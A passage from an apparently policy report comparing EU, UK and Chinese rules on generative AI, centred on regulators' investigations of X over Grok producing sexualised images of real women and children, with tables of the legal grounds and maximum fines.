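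Ofcom issues a notice telling each service what to include in its report, instead of using one fixed template. The Act lets Ofcom ask about matters such as how common illegal content is, how the service's algorithms work and how the provider handles complaints. Ofcom could therefore ask a search chatbot how many questions it refuses, what they are about and which filters trigger the refusals. But the Act does not require Ofcom to ask this, and the report may not cover answers that involve no search. Asking each service different questions could also make the reports harder to compare.

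Covered services of any size must explain the proactive technology they use to meet their safety duties, including what kind it is, when they use it and how it works. On its UK page, OpenAI names classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching. A user can learn from this that software checks her conversations, but not which tool rejected a particular question or how often that tool makes mistakes.

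### What Chinese services must disclose

Chinese providers must publish more about their services than about their moderation decisions. The Interim Measures require them to state the service's intended users and uses. The recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 adds the service's limitations, the personal data it collects and a summary of its models and algorithms. The authorities publish lists of services that have completed a filing, and a public app must display the name of its model and the filing number.

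These disclosures help a user check that a chatbot has official approval and find out which company made the model. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard requires a regular public report on blocked prompts, refusals or wrongly withheld answers. Officials see much more, because providers submit their blocked keywords and test questions when they file.

There are practical reasons to keep these documents private. Users could get around a published keyword list by changing a few characters, and developers could train their models on published test questions. Publishing only the refusal rate for each subject would carry much less risk, for example that a chatbot refused 2% of questions about health and 40% of questions about labour protests. A Chinese user can look up a chatbot's filing number, but has no official way to find out which subjects it avoids.

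## Enforcement, tested on the Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. Around the turn of 2026, people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and both the European Commission and Ofcom opened investigations within weeks. The case shows what the two regulators can do when a generative AI tool causes obvious harm, and how long they take to do it. China was not involved, so Chinese enforcement needs a separate example.

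### What happened on X

X users can reply publicly to someone's photograph and ask Grok's account to edit it. Grok generates the edited picture and publishes it in the same conversation in one step. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, dates the first reports of "undressed" pictures to late 2025.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit. On 22 January it estimated that Grok had produced three million sexualised images of women and children in a matter of days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about three million images. The sample also contained 101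 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

Sampling error hardly affects the three million figure, but the 23,000 figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000. CCDH's definition matters more than sampling error. It included people in underwear or swimwear, and CCDH did not check whether they had consented, so three million is not an estimate of illegal images. Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition. The New York Times, using a narrower category, estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women. Even that lower estimate is far too high to attribute to a few users who found an obscure workaround.

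X responded in three steps:

1. At the start of January, it threatened users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes its warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it.
2. On 9 January, it restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers.
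3. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

Only the third step changed what the system would produce. Threats take effect after an image has been made, and a paying subscriber can generate an undressed image of a colleague as easily as anyone else.

It is less clear how well the new safeguards worked. A Commission official was not convinced by X's measures when the investigation opened, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters for the finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said that the people shown had not consented. The article, published in October, does not date these tests, so they may have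 been run soon after the January change.

### The Commission's case

The Commission asked X for information about Grok on 19 September 2025 (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*) and opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) lists the provisions that X may have breached: Articles 34(1) and (2) on assessing systemic risks, Article 35(1) on reducing them, and Article 42(2) on reporting. The Commission also extended an older case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system.

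The Commission can use these provisions because X is a designated platform. It can ask what X did about the risks of adding Grok to a service already subject to the strictest duties, and whether X reported on those risks before launch. It does not have to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine, or whether Grok's pictures count as user content.

X's published risk reports look like strong evidence against it. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. The reports' sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with users' ages and children's access to X, which does little to protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

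Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between X and Grok, distinguished three variants of Grok, and concluded that it is either part of X or a "related system" under Article 34. X could argue that Grok is a separate product of a separate company. That argument is hard to sustain for the Grok account that posts pictures in conversations on X, but easier for the standalone app and website, which people can use without opening X.

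A missing assessment is also easier to prove than an inadequate filter. If X never assessed Grok, the Commission can establish a breach without agreeing with X on how many forbidden pictures a reasonable filter would miss. The Commission has faulted companies' risk assessments in several other cases, including the one in which it fined Temu. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for CCDH, notes that the Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary".

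Vergnolle still described the case as undecided on 3 December 2026. Other cases suggest this is normal. The Commission took two years to reach its first decision against X, a €120 million fine in December 2025 for matters such as misleading blue checkmarks. It opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Grok case took as long as the first X case, it would end in early 2028.

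A decision may not end the dispute either. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million fine, and that the US Justice Department has applied to support X. But the fine had some effect while the challenge was under way. X submitted a plan to correct its faults on transparency and researchers' access to data, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

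### Ofcom's case

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened an investigation on 12 January. The questions include whether X assessed the risks before making a significant change to its service, took proportionate steps to stop people encountering intimate images and child abuse material, and removed illegal content quickly. When X announced its new safeguards, Ofcom called them "a welcome development" but continued the investigation.

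British law covers X as a user-to-user service, and AI pictures that users share there count as user content. But Grok's own account posted many of the pictures, and content from a service's own chatbot might not count as user-generated. Ofcom has a good argument that it does, because a user chose the photograph and wrote the instruction, and so applied the tool. The argument would be weaker if Grok had posted such pictures without anyone asking.

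On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) confirmed that it could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok service because of the gap for standalone chatbots. The duties on illegal content could therefore cover a photograph altered to undress someone if Grok made it in a reply on X, but not if Grok made the same image in a private chat in its own app. Ofcom was considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

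The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, did not face this limit, because data protection law applies to the use of someone's photograph whether or not other users see the result. It opened an investigation into both X and xAI that day.

Ofcom also ran its own tests. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on 17 February, in which its researchers would use Ofcom's accounts and devices. This is a sensible way to examine a chatbot, since the company's documents may describe a filter that fails when a user rewords a request.

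In the latest update on the case, on 14 October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the regulator had also found that accounts without a verified age could, in certain circumstances, see pornography on X. X corrected this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside its inquiry into the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any fine, and planned another update before the end of the year.

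The table shows which legal notion decided each step.

| Step | Deciding notion | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commission investigates X | Designated platform | X must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Commission examines whether X reported before launch | New function with a critical impact | A missing assessment can itself be a breach |
| Ofcom investigates X | User-to-user sharing | Duties on illegal content apply |
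| Ofcom does not investigate illegal images from standalone Grok | No sharing or web search involved | Duties on illegal content do not apply |
| Ofcom considers an age-check case against xAI | Service that publishes pornography | xAI may have to keep children out |
| Information Commissioner investigates X and xAI | Use of personal data | Sharing is irrelevant |

### What the AI Act ban would have changed

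If the AI Act's ban on systems that make intimate or child abuse images had begun in December 2025 instead of December 2026, the biggest difference would have been that it covered xAI, as the provider of Grok, in the standalone app as well as on X. The ban does not depend on a platform being designated.

It would also have changed what a regulator had to prove. Users needed only simple prompts, so the forbidden result was foreseeable and required no technical modification, and the dispute would have been about safeguards. Test results in which Grok undressed someone after the user said she had not consented would have been very strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the Digital Services Act, the same results only help to show that X assessed or reduced its risks badly.

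But the ban would have included far fewer than the three million pictures that CCDH counted, because many showed people in swimwear, which the ban does not usually cover. X's own rule of 14 January, which mentions bikinis, is stricter in this respect. The ban would also have excluded some of the pictures of children, because the EU definition of child sexual abuse material generally requires sexual conduct or a depiction of sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes.

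Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another ban or should have enforced the law it had. Her case for enforcement is strong for Grok on X, because the duty to assess and reduce such risks already existed and a second law does not make the Commission act faster. The older law offered much less protection against standalone Grok and small undressing sites, so the ban fills a gap there.

According to the European Commission, people can complain to the authorities that enforce the ban or go directly to court, so victims do not have to depend on a regulator's priorities. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU one day after the ban began. That is far too soon to judge the ban, but it shows that not all operators will withdraw such sites voluntarily.

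### Maximum and actual penalties

The European laws set maximum fines as a share of worldwide revenue. The AI Act and the Online Safety Act also set a fixed amount, and the higher of the two normally applies. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the AI Act uses the lower one for small and medium-sized businesses. The table shows the maximum fines for two invented companies, in euros or pounds as appropriate. All their revenue is included in the calculation, and the second company is a small business under EU law.

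| Law | Maximum fine | Revenue of 1 billion | Revenue of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 6% | 60 million | 1.2 million |
| AI Act, banned systems | €35 million or 7% | 70 million | 1.4 million |
| AI Act, marking of AI output | €15 million or 3% | 30 million | 0.6 million |
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% | 100 million | 18 million |

Britain has the highest maximum fine in both cases, and for the small company it is almost a year's revenue. Regulators seldom impose fines close to these limits, because fines must be proportionate. Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks, and £30,000 for not answering an information request. The site introduced age checks. Ofcom had also fined an AI undressing site by January, for weak age checks and not for the pictures it made.

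Fines work badly against a company with no assets or staff in the country, so the power to cut off a service can matter more. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to do this routinely because of the effect on free expression. That effect would be very small for a site that only digitally undresses people, but blocking all of X to stop one function would also remove a great deal of lawful speech.

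#### Chinese orders and campaigns

China's Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 applies the penalties in other laws, and where those laws contain none, the authorities can issue a warning, publicly criticise the provider, order corrections or, in serious cases, suspend the service. Under the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, the maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited information is 10 million yuan, or a little over €1 million. Misusing personal data can lead to a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. For a large company, losing permission to operate would usually do more damage than a 10 million yuan fine.

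In 2024, the internet regulator's office in Chongqing's Jiulongpo district warned the company behind an AI writing website that had generated prohibited information. It ordered the company to improve its content checks and suspended the site's updates and AI writing function for 15 days, but did not impose a fine.

The Cyberspace Administration also runs campaigns against many services at once. One that began in April 2025 targeted AI products that had not completed the required filing or registration, and listed "one-click undressing" among the forbidden functions. By 20 June, the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, far quicker than anything in the Grok case. But the total does not show how many products generated undressed images of people and how many had merely failed to register. Nor did the authorities publish reasons for each case, which outsiders would need to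 check whether the treatment was fair.

### Pressure before a decision

X announced its most important change to Grok nine days after Ofcom first contacted it. Eleven months later, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had published a decision on whether X broke the law. The early contact therefore helped people whose photographs were circulating more than the formal procedures have so far.

Ofcom cannot take all the credit for the change. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes "mounting pressure" from several regulators, including an inquiry in California. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok a few days before the change, and bad publicity alone may have been enough. The age-check fault is clearer evidence of Ofcom's influence, because Ofcom found it, told X and got it corrected without a fine. Ofcom's earlier enforcement had also led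 to hash matching on services that people used to share child abuse images.

The threat of a formal decision probably makes such requests more effective. In January, the Commission warned that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments, so X had a reason to act before anyone had proved a breach. A company that expected no investigation could have waited for the news coverage to end.

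Informal pressure has two weaknesses. X can loosen a voluntary filter as easily as it tightened it, and may want to once attention moves elsewhere. Other companies also can't learn from a voluntary change what the law requires. If the Commission decides that Grok is a related system of X, providers of other chatbots built into large platforms will know that they have to assess those chatbots before launch.
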